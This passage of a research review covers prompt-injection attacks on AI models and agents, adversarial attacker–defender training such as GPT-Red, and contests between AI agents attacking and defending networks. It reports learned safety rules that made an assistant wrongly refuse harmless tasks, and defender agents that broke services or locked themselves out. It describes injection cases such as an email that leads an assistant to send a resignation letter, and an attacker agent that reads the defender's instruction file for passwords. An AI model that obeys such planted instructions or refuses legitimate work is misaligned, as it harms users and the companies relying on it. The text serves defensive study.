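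Attacks that beat Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, were also the most likely to work on other models. The retested sample included 44 of them, and they succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models. None of the sampled attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, a much weaker model, worked on Opus 4.5. An attacker therefore has good reason to practise on the strongest model available, and a defender learns little from attacks collected on weak models.

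Gray Swan has repeated the competition several times, most recently in August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Newer models also do better on a benchmark of prompt injections. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes figures showing that attacks succeeded within 15 attempts 2.0% of the time against Claude Opus 5, 16.5% against Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. He thinks that nobody can prevent prompt injection in general, but that developers are getting much better at blocking it in specific cases.

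These figures come from Anthropic's own report on Opus 5. The test was also static, since TechFeed describes the benchmark as 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios, developed by Anthropic with Gray Swan and the British and American government institutes. It replaced an older benchmark on which Claude models had almost reached the maximum score. Single attempts against the previous model, Opus 4.8, succeeded 0.5% of the time on the new benchmark. VentureBeat reports that when Gray Swan's adaptive attack tool targeted Opus 4.8 in coding tasks, single attempts succeeded 7.03% of the time, or 2.09% with extra safeguards. The tasks differ, so the tool's ability to adapt may not explain the whole gap, but anyone who relied on the benchmark alone would have underestimated the risk in coding.

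### What it is worth to raise the attacker's costs

One objection to Nasr and colleagues' conclusion is that almost any defence fails if the attacker has unlimited time and computing power. Most attackers have less of both than a research team at a large laboratory, so a defence that makes attacks take a hundred times as much work could be very useful even if such a team can beat it.

Nasr and colleagues reply that they set out to learn whether the defences work, not how much computation it takes to break them. They accept that some security, such as encryption, depends on how much computation an attack needs, but breaking encryption takes more than any existing technology can provide. They do not think a defence deserves the same trust if an attacker can defeat it by renting ordinary processors for a day.

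Their measurements are a stronger answer than this principle. Across the combinations of model and defence they tested on AgentDojo, the median number of queries in a successful search ranged from 13 to 110, and most searches gained little after the first 100 or 200. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, PIGuard raised the median from 13 queries to 46. That increase would matter little to an automated attacker, though it might matter to a person writing each attempt by hand. These medians leave out failed searches, which were common on GPT-5 Mini, so they understate how many queries it takes to attack the more resistant systems.

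Requiring more attempts also helps a defender more when the attacker has to make them against the real target. If every attempt has to be an email to the target company, 46 strange messages may alert someone, and the attacker may never see how the assistant responded. But an attacker who can buy access to the same assistant can practise in private, as malware authors do with antivirus products, and send only the version that worked. In a similar test, Jain and colleagues replayed sequences of inputs that had already succeeded. The sequences worked again in 67% of trials against the same model, but in only 12% against a different one. A company could therefore make private practice less useful by adding its own checks to a standard assistant, because the attacker's copy would no longer match the target.

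Repeated attempts do not always help an attacker as much as they would if each attempt were independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that strong attacks from another Gray Swan benchmark succeeded against that model 4.7% of the time within one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within a hundred. With independent attempts, the last two figures would have been 38% and over 99%. Some situations were probably much harder to attack than others, so attackers gained little by trying again in those. A 63% success rate is still far too high for a company if one successful attack can empty an account.

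Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI security, discusses an assistant that withstood 6,000 injection attempts. If these were a random sample of the attacks it will face, the true success rate would probably be below about 0.05%. But that estimate doesn't apply to more skilled attackers. Willison thinks the way developers train their models has made these attacks much harder, but he still advises against using such an assistant where a successful injection could do irreversible damage.

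The price of skilled attacks is also likely to fall. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) finds that more capable models make better adaptive attackers, partly because they reword injections to arouse less suspicion. If attackers can pay to use such models, a defence that only the best human testers could beat this year may face many attackers of similar ability next year.

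## GPT-Red: training attacker and defender together

If capable models make adaptive attacks easier, defenders can also use these models to attack their own systems first. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes a language model the company trained to do this. The training took about as much computing power as some of OpenAI's largest post-training runs, which turn a raw language model into a product. In tests by Nasr and colleagues, models trained on a fixed set of attacks failed against adapted ones. GPT-Red makes it possible to test whether a defender does better when it trains against an attacker that also keeps learning.

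### How the training works

OpenAI had already built a simpler attacker for the browsing assistant in ChatGPT Atlas, its web browser. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) explains that this attacker could test each injection on a simulated copy of the assistant before using it. The simulator showed the attacker everything the assistant did, along with its private reasoning, which outside attackers never see. In one attack it found, an email in the user's inbox told the assistant to send the chief executive a resignation letter on the user's behalf. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the assistant sent the letter. OpenAI then trained a new version of the assistant against the attacks the attacker had found.

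GPT-Red extends this to many kinds of task. Each training environment has a threat model, which specifies what the attacker controls and what counts as a successful attack. GPT-Red might control the body of an email, part of a local file, a banner on a web page or the output of a tool. When it attacks the assistant that summarises email, for instance, GPT-Red controls one message and tries to make the assistant forward the company's invoices to a stranger. It writes the message, watches what the assistant does and tries again.

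GPT-Red gets a reward if the assistant forwards the invoices. The assistant gets a reward for resisting the attack and completing the user's task, so it can't do well by refusing to read email. Both then learn from the result. This is self-play in the broad sense, since the two sides are different models with opposite goals.

GPT-Red trains against a varied population of defenders that all learn at the same time. With only one opponent, it could do well by exploiting a quirk of that model, as the Go adversary did with KataGo. OpenAI expects the improving defenders to force GPT-Red to find stronger and more varied attacks.

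By the end of its training, GPT-Red could break nearly every model it faced, up to and including GPT-5.5. Once training was finished, OpenAI used GPT-Red to write prompt injections for training the production model GPT-5.6. Earlier versions of GPT-Red had done the same for each production model since GPT-5.3. OpenAI uses GPT-Red only internally because it would be useful to real attackers.

### How strong the attacker is

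OpenAI compared GPT-Red with human testers by recreating the prompt-injection competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe, whose scenarios were not in GPT-Red's training. GPT-Red found a successful attack on GPT-5.1 in 84% of the scenarios, and the human testers did so in 13%. The human figure is surprisingly low, since people in the original competition beat even the most resistant model in 35% of scenarios. OpenAI's testers may have had far fewer attempts or faced a stricter rule for success, so GPT-Red's lead over determined people could be smaller than in this comparison.

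OpenAI also tested GPT-Red against an AI agent that manages a vending machine in its office. GPT-Red received a description of the system and practised on a simulated copy. This was enough for it to achieve all three of its goals against the real agent: it cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, got the agent to order an item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancelled another customer's order.

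### Which results involve a new attacker

OpenAI reports figures for GPT-5.6 Sol, the main model of that generation, from several kinds of test. For a defender, the important difference between the tests is whether the model had already trained against the attacker.

| Result for GPT-5.6 Sol | Source of the attacks |
|---|---|
| 0.05% of direct injections succeed | GPT-Red, which also wrote attacks for the model's training |
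| Under 10% of "fake chain-of-thought" attacks succeed, compared with over 95% on GPT-5.1 | A kind of attack that an early GPT-Red discovered |
| Six times fewer failures than the best model of four months earlier | OpenAI's hardest benchmark of direct injections; attackers not stated |
| Over 97% accuracy | Several benchmarks of indirect injections in browsing and developer tools; attackers not stated |

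As the terms are usually used, a direct attacker writes to the model and an indirect attacker plants text where the model will read it. The Hacker News identifies the earlier model in the sixfold comparison as GPT-5.5.

The 0.05% figure is the most impressive result, but it is also the least informative about how GPT-5.6 Sol would handle new attackers. OpenAI measured it in environments held out of training, so the model has not simply memorised the scenarios, but it had trained extensively against GPT-Red's style of attack. KataGo also learned to beat the adversary it had trained against, then lost many games to a retrained one. A similar test here would be to resume GPT-Red's training with GPT-5.6 Sol as its target and measure how much computing power it needs to start winning again. OpenAI reports that scaling up self-play has repeatedly exposed new threats to existing models, so a stronger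 successor to GPT-Red would probably find new threats to GPT-5.6 Sol.

Two tests from outside OpenAI give a rough idea of how well the protection carries over to other attackers. Jain and colleagues' adaptive attacker beat GPT-5.4 in 9.5% of contests, although OpenAI had already used a precursor of GPT-Red in that model's training. In figures from Anthropic that Schneier quotes, attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol itself succeeded within 15 attempts 20.0% of the time. If the attempts were independent, that would be about 1.5% per attempt, some 30 times the 0.05% rate for GPT-Red's own attacks. The ratio is only a rough guide, because Anthropic is a competitor and its benchmark uses other scenarios and perhaps other kinds of injection, but 0.05% is clearly not a safe estimate of how often other attackers will succeed.

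OpenAI also acknowledges that GPT-Red is weak at attacks that unfold over several exchanges and has limited ability to carry out attacks that hide instructions in images, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Training with GPT-Red therefore gives a model little practice against an attacker who first builds trust over several messages or puts instructions in a picture on a web page.

### When the attacker repeats itself

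A trained attacker may settle on a few attacks that work, even if it can carry out others. The defender then learns to resist those few and gets no practice against the rest. OpenAI knew of this problem before it built GPT-Red. Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, note that earlier automated attackers were usually either varied or effective, but not both. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* adds that these attackers tended to repeat known strategies or produce new ones that failed.

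Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, measured this narrowing in a small version of co-training. The attacker and defender were open models, Qwen2.5-14B and Phi-4-mini. In each update, the attacker wrote 16 jailbreaks for each of 96 forbidden requests, and a classifier judged whether the defender had complied. An attack's reward r was 1 for success and 0 for failure. The strength with which the update encouraged or discouraged an attack was

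A = (r − r̄) / σ,

where r̄ is the average reward of the 16 attacks on the same request and σ is their standard deviation. If four of the 16 succeed, each success gets about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. These values are the same whether the four successes use four different tricks or reword a single one, so the attacker gains nothing from variety.

After every two attacker updates, the defender trained on up to 64 successful attacks, each paired with a refusal, and on some harmless requests that it should still answer. Tava ran the procedure three times, with 24 attacker updates and 12 defender updates per run.

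Tava measured variety with a model that turns each attack into a list of numbers, so that similar texts lie close together. The diversity score is the average distance between attacks on the same request, divided by the same average for the untrained attacker. A score of 1 means the attacker has kept its original variety. The three runs ended with scores of 0.63, 0.61 and 0.63. Attacks that presented the request as fiction or a hypothetical grew from 14% of successes in the first three updates to 63% in the last three.

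Meanwhile, the attacks became more effective. The attacker's first-attempt success rate against the original, untrained defender rose from at most 4% to between 58% and 85%. The success rate against the current defender also rose, from about 4% to 40%, even though that defender was training on such attacks. Each defender update was brief, which may explain why the defender fell behind.

The loss of variety is probably real but somewhat smaller than these scores suggest. The attacks grew longer, and longer texts tend to score as more alike. When Tava compared attacks of similar length, the scores were 0.71, 0.68 and 0.72. Tava also chose the stopping point after seeing that diversity had fallen, which makes the statistical evidence look stronger than it is.

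A follow-up paper, *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026), compared three versions of the training to look for the cause.

| Version | Diversity after 12 attacker updates | Diversity after 24 | Attacks that succeed after 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both sides learn | 0.89 | 0.55 | 84% |
| Defender stays fixed | 0.50 | 0.52 | 67% |
| Both learn, attacker at half the learning rate | 1.00 | 0.71 | 53% |

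The last column again uses the untrained defender. When both sides learned, diversity rose to 1.14 before it began to fall. This partly supports OpenAI's expectation that an improving defender forces the attacker to vary its methods. But training the defender only delayed the narrowing by about six attacker updates, and the final score was nearly the same as with a fixed defender.

Tava attributes the narrowing to the reward. Attacks that resembled earlier successes were 10 to 15 percentage points more likely to succeed, so rewarding only success steers the attacker towards such attacks. By the end of the version in which both sides learned, more than 80% of attacks began with the same four words. Tava did not test a different reward, so the reward explanation is still a hypothesis. Each version also ran only once, and two of them already differed by 0.16 before their settings did.

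Neither study tested the trained defender on the kinds of attack that the attacker had abandoned, so the harm to the defender remains an inference. The obvious remedy is to reward the attacker for variety. Beutel and colleagues do this by rewarding attacks that differ from earlier ones, and they also separate choosing attack goals from searching for attacks that achieve them.

GPT-Red has a broader range of opponents and environments than Tava's attacker, which should slow any narrowing of its attacks. OpenAI does not publish a measure of how varied the attacks are. GPT-Red's success in unfamiliar scenarios doesn't show that they are varied, because a single trick may work in many scenarios. In the competition that OpenAI copied, one participant's near-identical attacks worked in many scenarios.

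### Defenders that learn while in use

GPT-5.6 Sol was exposed to GPT-Red's attacks before its release. A defender can also keep learning from attacks after release, so it doesn't depend on the developer finding them first. Three studies from 2026 try this with language models.

Fallah, Naihin and colleagues (2026), in *CLaaS* ("continual learning as a service"), gave a small model, Qwen3-8B, several rules to follow at once while another model tried to make it break one. After each failed attempt, the attacker saw the reply and a program's verdict on it. The untrained defender followed every rule in 54.3% of scenarios when the attacker had one turn, 27.2% when it had three, and 16.1% when it had five.

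Extra attempts alone would explain a fall at least this large. If each attempt independently had a 54.3% chance of failing, the defender would withstand three attempts 16% of the time and five attempts less than 5% of the time. The model did better, presumably because some scenarios were hard to break however often the attacker tried. These figures therefore don't show how much the attacker gained from adapting.

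The defender then worked through 100 scenarios in five groups, and the system adjusted a small set of added weights as it went. Under the most successful training method, the model received its earlier answer and the program's comments, used them to write a better answer, and learned to give such answers without them. Its defence rate against the three-turn attacker rose from 27.2% to 75.2%. Fallah and colleagues do not report the adapted model's rate against five turns. On groups of scenarios that the model had not yet reached, its defence rate averaged 61.2%.

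The other two systems change the written rules around the model, not its weights. In *RvB* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), one AI agent wrote jailbreaks and another added rules to a guardrail after each successful attack. Over four rounds, the share of new attacks the guardrail stopped rose from 0% to 45%. A successful attack took about 11 turns in the last round, up from 1.5 at the start.

*Self-Evolving Defense* (Le, Gondi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, SED, in which a judge reads the full record of what an assistant did after each task. If the assistant caused harm, SED turns the failure into a general rule and files it with related rules. It then adds the most relevant rules to the prompt for later tasks. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the assistant, SED reduced the success rate of one kind of adaptive jailbreak from 98% of requests to 17.8%, and of another from 50% to 7.8%.

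The form of the memory seems to matter a lot. Fallah and colleagues also tried putting feedback from earlier attacks directly into the prompt, and their model ended at 24.1%, slightly worse than with no learning. When Le and colleagues gave their assistant only records of past attacks, the stronger jailbreak still succeeded 42.3% of the time. Turning the records into rules lowered this to 28.1%, and organising the rules lowered it further, to the final 17.8%. The two studies used very different models, which may explain part of the difference.

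All three systems improved against the attackers they trained with. For each study, the last column below gives the test that came closest to an attack from outside training.

| System | Attacks stopped before learning | Attacks stopped after learning | Test on newer or different attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLaaS, three attacker turns | 27.2% | 75.2% | 61.2% on scenarios not yet reached |
| RvB guardrail | 0% | 45% | 99% on JailbreakBench, up from 96% |
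| SED protecting GLM-5.2 | 76.6% | 90.6% | 86.6% when learning stopped after 100 requests |

The RvB result is the weakest evidence of generalisation, although it looks the best. JailbreakBench is a fixed set of prompts, and the guardrail stopped 96% of them before it had learned anything. It also reached 100% on AdvBench, another fixed set. The same guardrail still failed more than half the time against an attacker that kept adapting.

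SED's result is more useful because the attacker kept adapting after SED stopped learning. The frozen rules gave most of the benefit, and continued learning added four percentage points. But these are cumulative rates over the whole run, and the method of attack stayed the same throughout. SED also started each benchmark with an empty memory, so the results don't show whether rules from one benchmark help on another. Le and colleagues acknowledge that SED may do less well against attacks that differ substantially from past failures. Fortuna's first premise describes the same limitation, although the CLaaS and SED results show that learning can carry over to new cases of a familiar kind.

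### The price of learning

Learning new defences can damage old ones. In the CLaaS study, the best method lost an average of 4.2 percentage points on earlier scenarios by the end of training, while putting feedback in the prompt lost 8.9. Training several times on each experience helped the model learn from few examples, but it could make training unstable. One method's defence rate rose from 31.2% to 43.9% when the system kept each experience for up to 25 updates, then collapsed when the limit was 50. Written rules are less likely to damage old defences, since a new rule need not overwrite an old one. In RvB, later guardrails did better than earlier ones even on the earliest attacks.

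Accumulated rules can also block legitimate work. Le and colleagues gave an assistant 14 rules that SED had learned from attacks, then set it harmless tasks. It wrongly refused 5.1% of them, up from 0%, and its average score fell from 66.9% to 64.7%. When SED kept learning during the harmless tasks, the score fell further, to 63.1%, because the judge misclassified some legitimate work as harmful. One such task involved paying an investigator through a hidden website, and the resulting rule interfered with similar tasks. Huang and colleagues report very few false alarms for their guardrail. OpenAI claims that GPT-5.6's robustness did not come from refusing more legitimate requests, but publishes no figures for this.

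Huang and colleagues also tested their method on software, where an overly cautious repair can break the program. Their agents repaired nine of ten flaws in a pharmacy management system without interrupting its service. For up to 60% of the flaws, repairs by a comparison system without an opposing attacker stopped the attack but broke part of the service. The attacker's precise reports seem to have helped the defender change the right code, though ten flaws in one application are a small test.

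A defender that learns in use is also vulnerable because attackers supply some of the material it learns from. Someone who wants to disrupt a company's payments could send attacks that closely resemble real invoices, hoping the assistant will learn to reject invoices in general. An attacker could also try to get a false lesson into its memory. Le and colleagues cite two studies in which planted experiences gave attackers lasting influence over self-improving agents. SED's judge is the same model as the assistant it protects, so a text that deceives one may well deceive the other. The attacks in the SED experiments did not target its memory, so the low success rates don't measure this risk.

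OpenAI avoids most of this danger by generating its own training attacks, but users then have to wait for a new version of the model. A company could also have a person approve each new rule before it takes effect, which would fit Fortuna's case for human partners. The workload might be modest, since SED condensed 491 harmful episodes into 96 rules in one set of tests.

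## AI agents attacking and defending the same networks

Defending a company's network involves more than a guardrail's task of judging the text and actions that reach it. The defender also has to find and repair the network's weak points and shut out intruders without cutting off its users. Attack/defence contests, in which each side protects its own machines while attacking the other side's, let researchers measure attack and defence under the same conditions. If Fortuna is right that defenders need AI to generalise more than attackers do, equally capable AI systems should do better at attack than at defence.

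### The Cyber Grand Challenge

The US defence research agency DARPA set the pattern for contests between machines with its Cyber Grand Challenge. Seven computer systems competed without human help in the final, held in Las Vegas in August 2016. Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, describe how the systems scanned hosts, deployed patches (software changes meant to remove a flaw) and competed head-to-head on an isolated network. The systems all ran the same programs, which contained deliberate flaws. The final lasted nearly a hundred rounds of a few minutes each, and in any round a system could submit exploits against its rivals' programs and patches for its own.

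In simplified form, a system's score for each program in each round was

availability × security × attack.

The availability score ranged from 0 to 1 and fell if the program slowed down or stopped working properly. The security score was 2 if no rival exploited the program in that round and 1 if any did. The attack score was 1 plus the fraction of rivals whose copy of the program the system had exploited.

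Because the three numbers multiply, a program that is down scores zero however secure it is. Installing a patch took the program out of service for one round. If rivals exploit a flaw in each of the n remaining rounds and the system has no exploit of its own, leaving the flaw open earns n points. A perfect patch earns nothing in the first round and 2 points in each later one, for a total of 2(n − 1), which is more than n if more than two rounds remain. If no rival ever finds the flaw, patching only loses points. A patch that cuts availability below one half earns less in every round than leaving the flaw open.

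DARPA also let the systems inspect their rivals' patched programs. A system could copy a good patch or try to bypass a bad one, so the contest rewarded systems that learned from one round to the next.

### Twenty-three matches of 15 minutes

*Cybersecurity AI* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2025) reports a contest of this kind between agents based on language models. The matches took place on Battlegrounds, a service the training company Hack The Box used to host such contests until June 2025. In each match, two teams received identical Linux machines with security flaws. Each team had one agent attacking the other's machine and one defending its own, and all four agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.

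Alias Robotics, a Spanish company, led both this study and *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*. It develops CAI, the harness that runs the agents in both studies. It also sells such agents, so it benefits if people conclude that defenders need their own AI. Balassone and colleagues end their paper by recommending CAI to defenders.

A team could earn 100 points for capturing a file from an ordinary user's account, 200 for one that only an administrator could read, and up to 200 for keeping its services running. Only one attacker captured both files, earning 300 points. It logged in to a file server that was open to anyone and downloaded a record of commands a user had typed. The record contained a database password that also worked for remote login. Once inside, the agent found a copy of the Python interpreter that ran with administrator rights and used it to take over the machine.

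In another match, a defender noticed that a service gave a debugging tool to anyone who connected. The defender backed up the service's script, removed the debugging option and restarted the service, which kept working.

The 23 matches gave 46 deployments, one for each team in each match.

| Result | Deployments | Share | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker gained access | 13 | 28.3% | 17%–43% |
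| Defender found a flaw | 28 | 60.9% | 47%–74% |
| Defender patched a flaw | 25 | 54.3% | 40%–68% |
| Patched, with services fully available | 11 | 23.9% | 14%–38% |
| Patched, fully available and no intrusion | 7 | 15.2% | 8%–28% |

Defenders seem to be well ahead of attackers only when they don't have to keep services running. Defending agents often changed settings unrelated to the flaw, such as those for remote login, which made their services less available. Twelve of the 23 matches ended in draws. Of the other 11, differences in availability decided ten and captured files decided one.

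Balassone and colleagues compared the rates with Fisher's exact test, which gives the probability of a gap at least as large as the observed one if attack and defence were equally likely to succeed. For 13 successful attacks against 25 patches, it is 1.9%, below the usual 5% threshold for significance. For 13 against 11 it is 81%, and for 13 against 7 it is 21%. The paper therefore reports no significant difference once defence has to preserve availability, and describes this as near-parity.

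That is weak evidence of parity, because a small experiment can easily miss a large difference. The 95% confidence interval for the attackers' lead over the strictest form of defence runs from −3.6 to 29.7 percentage points, so the data are consistent with anything from a slight advantage for defenders to a large one for attackers. If the true rates were 28% and 15%, an experiment of this size would miss the difference at least two times in three. Detecting it four times in five would take more than 150 deployments.

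The effective sample is also smaller than 46 because the two teams in a match share the same kind of machine. In 16 of the 23 matches, either both defenders patched a flaw or neither did, compared with about 12 expected if their results were independent. The paper calls its test conservative because the test ignores the pairing of attack and defence within a match, but the test also ignores the similarity between teams, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

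The definition of "defence" affects the result even more. The strictest measure counts a machine as defended only if its defender patched something. In the match results, another 11 machines stayed fully available and free of intruders without any patch, because the attacker failed. With these included, 39% of machines came through unharmed. Their owner would be happy with either outcome, but the additional 11 are little evidence of the defender's skill.

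Patching did not clearly keep attackers out either. They got into 8 of the 25 machines whose defender had patched a flaw and 5 of the other 21. Some of the intrusions on patched machines may have happened before the patch, and machines with obvious flaws were probably easier both to attack and to repair.

The defenders also started with a large advantage. Each had the administrator's password for its machine and could read every file on it, while the attacker had only the machine's network address. This is realistic, since companies control their own machines, but it makes the higher patching rate poor evidence for the paper's suggestion that language models are naturally better at recognising dangerous patterns than at inventing attacks. That suggestion conflicts with Fortuna's fourth premise, and the matches cannot settle the disagreement, because attackers and defenders differed in access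 as well as in how much they had to generalise.

Fifteen minutes was probably too short for many attacks, which need several steps in sequence. People also had to redirect agents that got stuck, so the agents were not fully autonomous. Although both teams used the same model and tools, one team won nine of the 11 decisive matches. This could be due to chance or to an unnoticed difference between the teams, but the researchers did not vary the teams' order or setup to check.

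### Adding defenders to a cyber range

A cyber range is a simulated computer network for practising or testing attack and defence. Most ranges are static, meaning that nobody defends the machines during an attack. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues tested the effect of adding AI defenders. Their attacker was Claude Opus 4.6, a stronger model than Sonnet 4. Opus 4.6 captured 67 of 164 flags, the files that mark a successful intrusion, in one-hour sessions on eight undefended networks from MHBench, an open-source platform.

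On two of these networks, they then placed defenders in three ways:

- In the chokepoint arrangement, a single agent guarded one host that the attacker was likely to pass through.
- In the per-machine arrangement, every host had its own agent, and the agents did not coordinate.
- In the central arrangement, one agent had administrator access to all the hosts.

The table shows the results with Opus 4.6 as both attacker and defender. The ranges for the chokepoint on the larger network cover three choices of host.

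| Defence | Flags captured, 6 hosts | Flags captured, 30 hosts | Defender's cost, 30 hosts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 of 6 | 20 of 30 | – |
| Chokepoint | 4 of 6 | 18–21 of 30 | $1.85–$2.30 |
| Per-machine | 0 of 6 | 0 of 30 | $63 |
| Central | 0 of 6 | 0 of 30 | $1.31 |

Securing a single host made little difference because the networks contained others with the same flaw. On the small network, the defender secured one web server within five minutes, but the attacker exploited the same flaw on the other. On the large network, nine more web servers had the flaw.

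The complete prevention in the last two rows overstates how well the defenders did. On the 30-host network, they set every machine's firewall to refuse connections by default. This stopped the attacker from capturing anything, but it also made all the servers unreachable, so customers couldn't have used them. The experiment did not score availability, but under the rules of the Cyber Grand Challenge a defence like this would have earned nothing.

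One chokepoint defender also locked itself out of a machine by setting the firewall to refuse all connections before adding any exceptions. This stopped attacks on that machine, so it counted as a partial success in the scoring.

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues then used two professional exercises from the company CYBER RANGES. One simulates a technology company's network, and the other simulates the linked systems of a healthcare provider and a government agency. The defender had full plans of the network, administrator passwords and a 30-minute head start. It was either Opus 4.6 or alias2-mini, a smaller Alias Robotics model that customers can run on their own computers.

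| Network | Defender | Duration | Hosts taken over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company | None | 4 h 11 min | 11 of 13 |
| Company | Opus 4.6 | 12 h 9 min | 6 of 13 |
| Company | alias2-mini | 4 h 45 min | 11 of 13 |
| Healthcare and government | None | About 48 h over several sessions | 16 |
| Healthcare and government | Opus 4.6 | 6 h 53 min | 0 of 15 |
| Healthcare and government | alias2-mini | 4 h 39 min | 0 of 15 |

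On the company network, Opus 4.6 changed all the users' passwords and blocked thousands of attempts to guess them. But it left the factory password on the monitoring system, which records commands run on the network. The attacker logged in to that system and found an administrator's new password in the recorded commands the defender had used to change passwords. It then took over the accounts for the whole network. The defence still tripled the time the attack took and roughly halved the number of hosts lost.

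The alias2-mini defender noticed suspicious connections on this network after about 20 minutes, compared with about two hours for Opus 4.6. The earlier detection didn't help, because alias2-mini changed no users' passwords and left the monitoring system open. Four hours in, it switched off password login on its own machine without first setting up a login key. This locked it out and left the network without a defender for the rest of the session.

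On the healthcare and government network, Opus 4.6 detected the attacker after 32 minutes and blocked it 16 minutes later. The alias2-mini defender protected the wrong part of the network and put firewall rules on its own machine. The attacker still made no progress, apparently because strong passwords and limits on login attempts were already in place.

Comparing these results with the 16 hosts lost in the undefended case exaggerates what either defender achieved there. In one undefended session of just over four hours, the attacker took three of the 15 hosts, and in another of more than 11 hours it took eight. In a session as short as the defended ones, an unopposed attacker might have taken only a few hosts. But the researchers stopped both defended sessions because the attacker was no longer making progress, so more time might not have helped it.

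The paper's headline claim is that defenders reduce attacker success to between 0% and 55%. The upper figure matches the result on the company network, where six hosts were lost with a defender and 11 without. The range leaves out the chokepoint runs, in which the attacker captured 60% to 70% of the flags, and the company network runs with alias2-mini, in which the defence had no effect on the final count. Despite instructions to be stealthy, the attacker made far more noise than a careful intruder would, and Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues accept that this probably made detection look easier than it is.

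### Do equal models keep the contest balanced?

When Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues ran Opus 4.6 as both attacker and defender, the attacker took control of one professional network and failed to enter the other, and neither contest was close. These results give little support to their argument that cyber ranges with AI defenders will stay difficult as models improve because each gain in attack will bring an equal gain in defence.

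On the 6- and 30-host networks, alias2-mini defended almost exactly as well as Opus 4.6. Defensive success there depended mainly on how many machines the defenders could reach, not on how capable the model was. As an attacker, however, alias2-mini captured no flags on any MHBench network. Attacking seems to have required much more capability than defending, so better models could help attackers more than defenders on such networks, at least when defenders don't also have to keep services running.

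To test the claim, researchers would have to use successive generations of models as both attacker and defender on the same network and check whether the attacker's success rate stays level. The study used the same attacking model in every defended run and seems to have run each arrangement only once, although its authors say that results vary between runs and need statistical evaluation.

The attacker also found opportunities outside the network it was supposed to attack. In one early experiment, both agents worked from a shared management machine. The attacker read the file containing the defender's instructions, including its administrator passwords, and used them to get past everything the defender had done. The researchers then put the agents on separate machines. The designers had not thought of this route, which fits the premise that opponents can always make new tasks, but reading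 an exposed password is not a new technique.

### Policies trained against one attacker

Language models start with general knowledge of computers. Researchers also train defenders from scratch in simulated networks by reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and learns to favour those that earn more reward. This produces a policy, which assigns an action to each situation the defender may observe. The simulated attackers usually follow scripts, so researchers can change the attacker's strategy while keeping the network the same. They can therefore test the first premise in a more controlled way than in the contests between language models.

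Suppose a network has ten real machines and ten decoys, and a defender has learned to rely on the decoys. An attacker that picks targets at random has an even chance of hitting a decoy each time, so the defender catches it within five attempts 97% of the time. Another attacker follows saved logins from one real machine to the next and never touches a decoy, so the same defender never catches it, even though the network hasn't changed.

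Masukawa, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *CyberWorld*, express this by separating the attacker's choices from the mechanics of the network. For a given situation and defensive action,

P(next state) = the sum, over all attacker actions a, of P(a) × P(next state, given a).

Only P(a) depends on the attacker. A policy trained against one attacker learns which actions work on average under that attacker's probabilities, and those averages may be wrong for a different attacker.

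They also prove a limit on how much reward a fixed policy can lose when the attacker changes:

loss ≤ 2γR/(1 − γ)² × d.

R is the largest possible reward or penalty in one step, and γ is a number just below 1 that sets how much future rewards count. d is the largest difference, in any situation, between the probabilities that the two attackers give to the same set of actions. The experiments use γ = 0.997, which makes the limit informative only if d is below about 0.3%, because for larger changes it exceeds the greatest possible loss. The formula therefore guarantees limited harm only for tiny changes in the attacker, and the harm from larger changes has to be measured in experiments.

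In *Zero Trust-Enabled Adaptive Incident Response Using Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Godin and colleagues (2026) trained defenders on a simulated network of 15 hosts against an attacker that chose its targets at random. They then tested the defenders, without retraining, against one attacker that spread to neighbouring hosts before going deeper and another that followed a single path towards valuable machines.

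Three of the four defenders were a set of fixed rules, a plain learned policy, and a two-level policy that chose a part of the network before choosing an action. All three did significantly worse on at least one security measure against both new attackers. Their mix of actions hardly changed. The fixed rules and the plain policy kept placing decoys, and the two-level policy kept disconnecting whole machines.

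Lee and colleagues' own system, ZT-AIR, lost the least. It used the same two levels but could also take milder actions, such as withdrawing a machine's access rights or restricting incoming connections, and it shifted between these actions as the attacker changed. In the original setting, it caused only 28% as much disruption as the two-level policy, based on disruption scores the researchers assigned to each action. But ZT-AIR had tools the other defenders lacked, so its advantage does not come purely from better generalisation. Even ZT-AIR performed somewhat worse against both new attackers, which were scripts that did not respond to the defence.

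An attacker may also gain actions that did not exist during the defender's training. *Adaptive Cyber-Defense for Evolving Attacker Capabilities using Reinforcement Learning and Behavior Trees* (2026) studies this case in CAGE 2, a widely used simulated network. To learn how an attacker would use the new actions, the researchers trained attackers against the existing defence, then retrained the defender against them. The defender's rewards rose significantly, attackers succeeded less often, and the defender remained robust against the original attackers. As with KataGo, resistance to earlier attackers does not show how the retrained defender would perform against the next one.

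Quick retraining would reduce the harm from each change of attacker. Masukawa and colleagues' defender learns a model of how the network behaves and practises mostly inside that model. In its best case, it overtook a simple fixed rule after about 3,600 steps in the simulator, or 72 simulated attacks. A standard method needed millions of steps and did not always succeed. But the researchers trained a defender from scratch for each scripted attacker and did not test whether knowledge of the network carries over to another attacker. A company would also have to notice a new attacker and understand what it does before it could simulate that attacker and retrain the defender.

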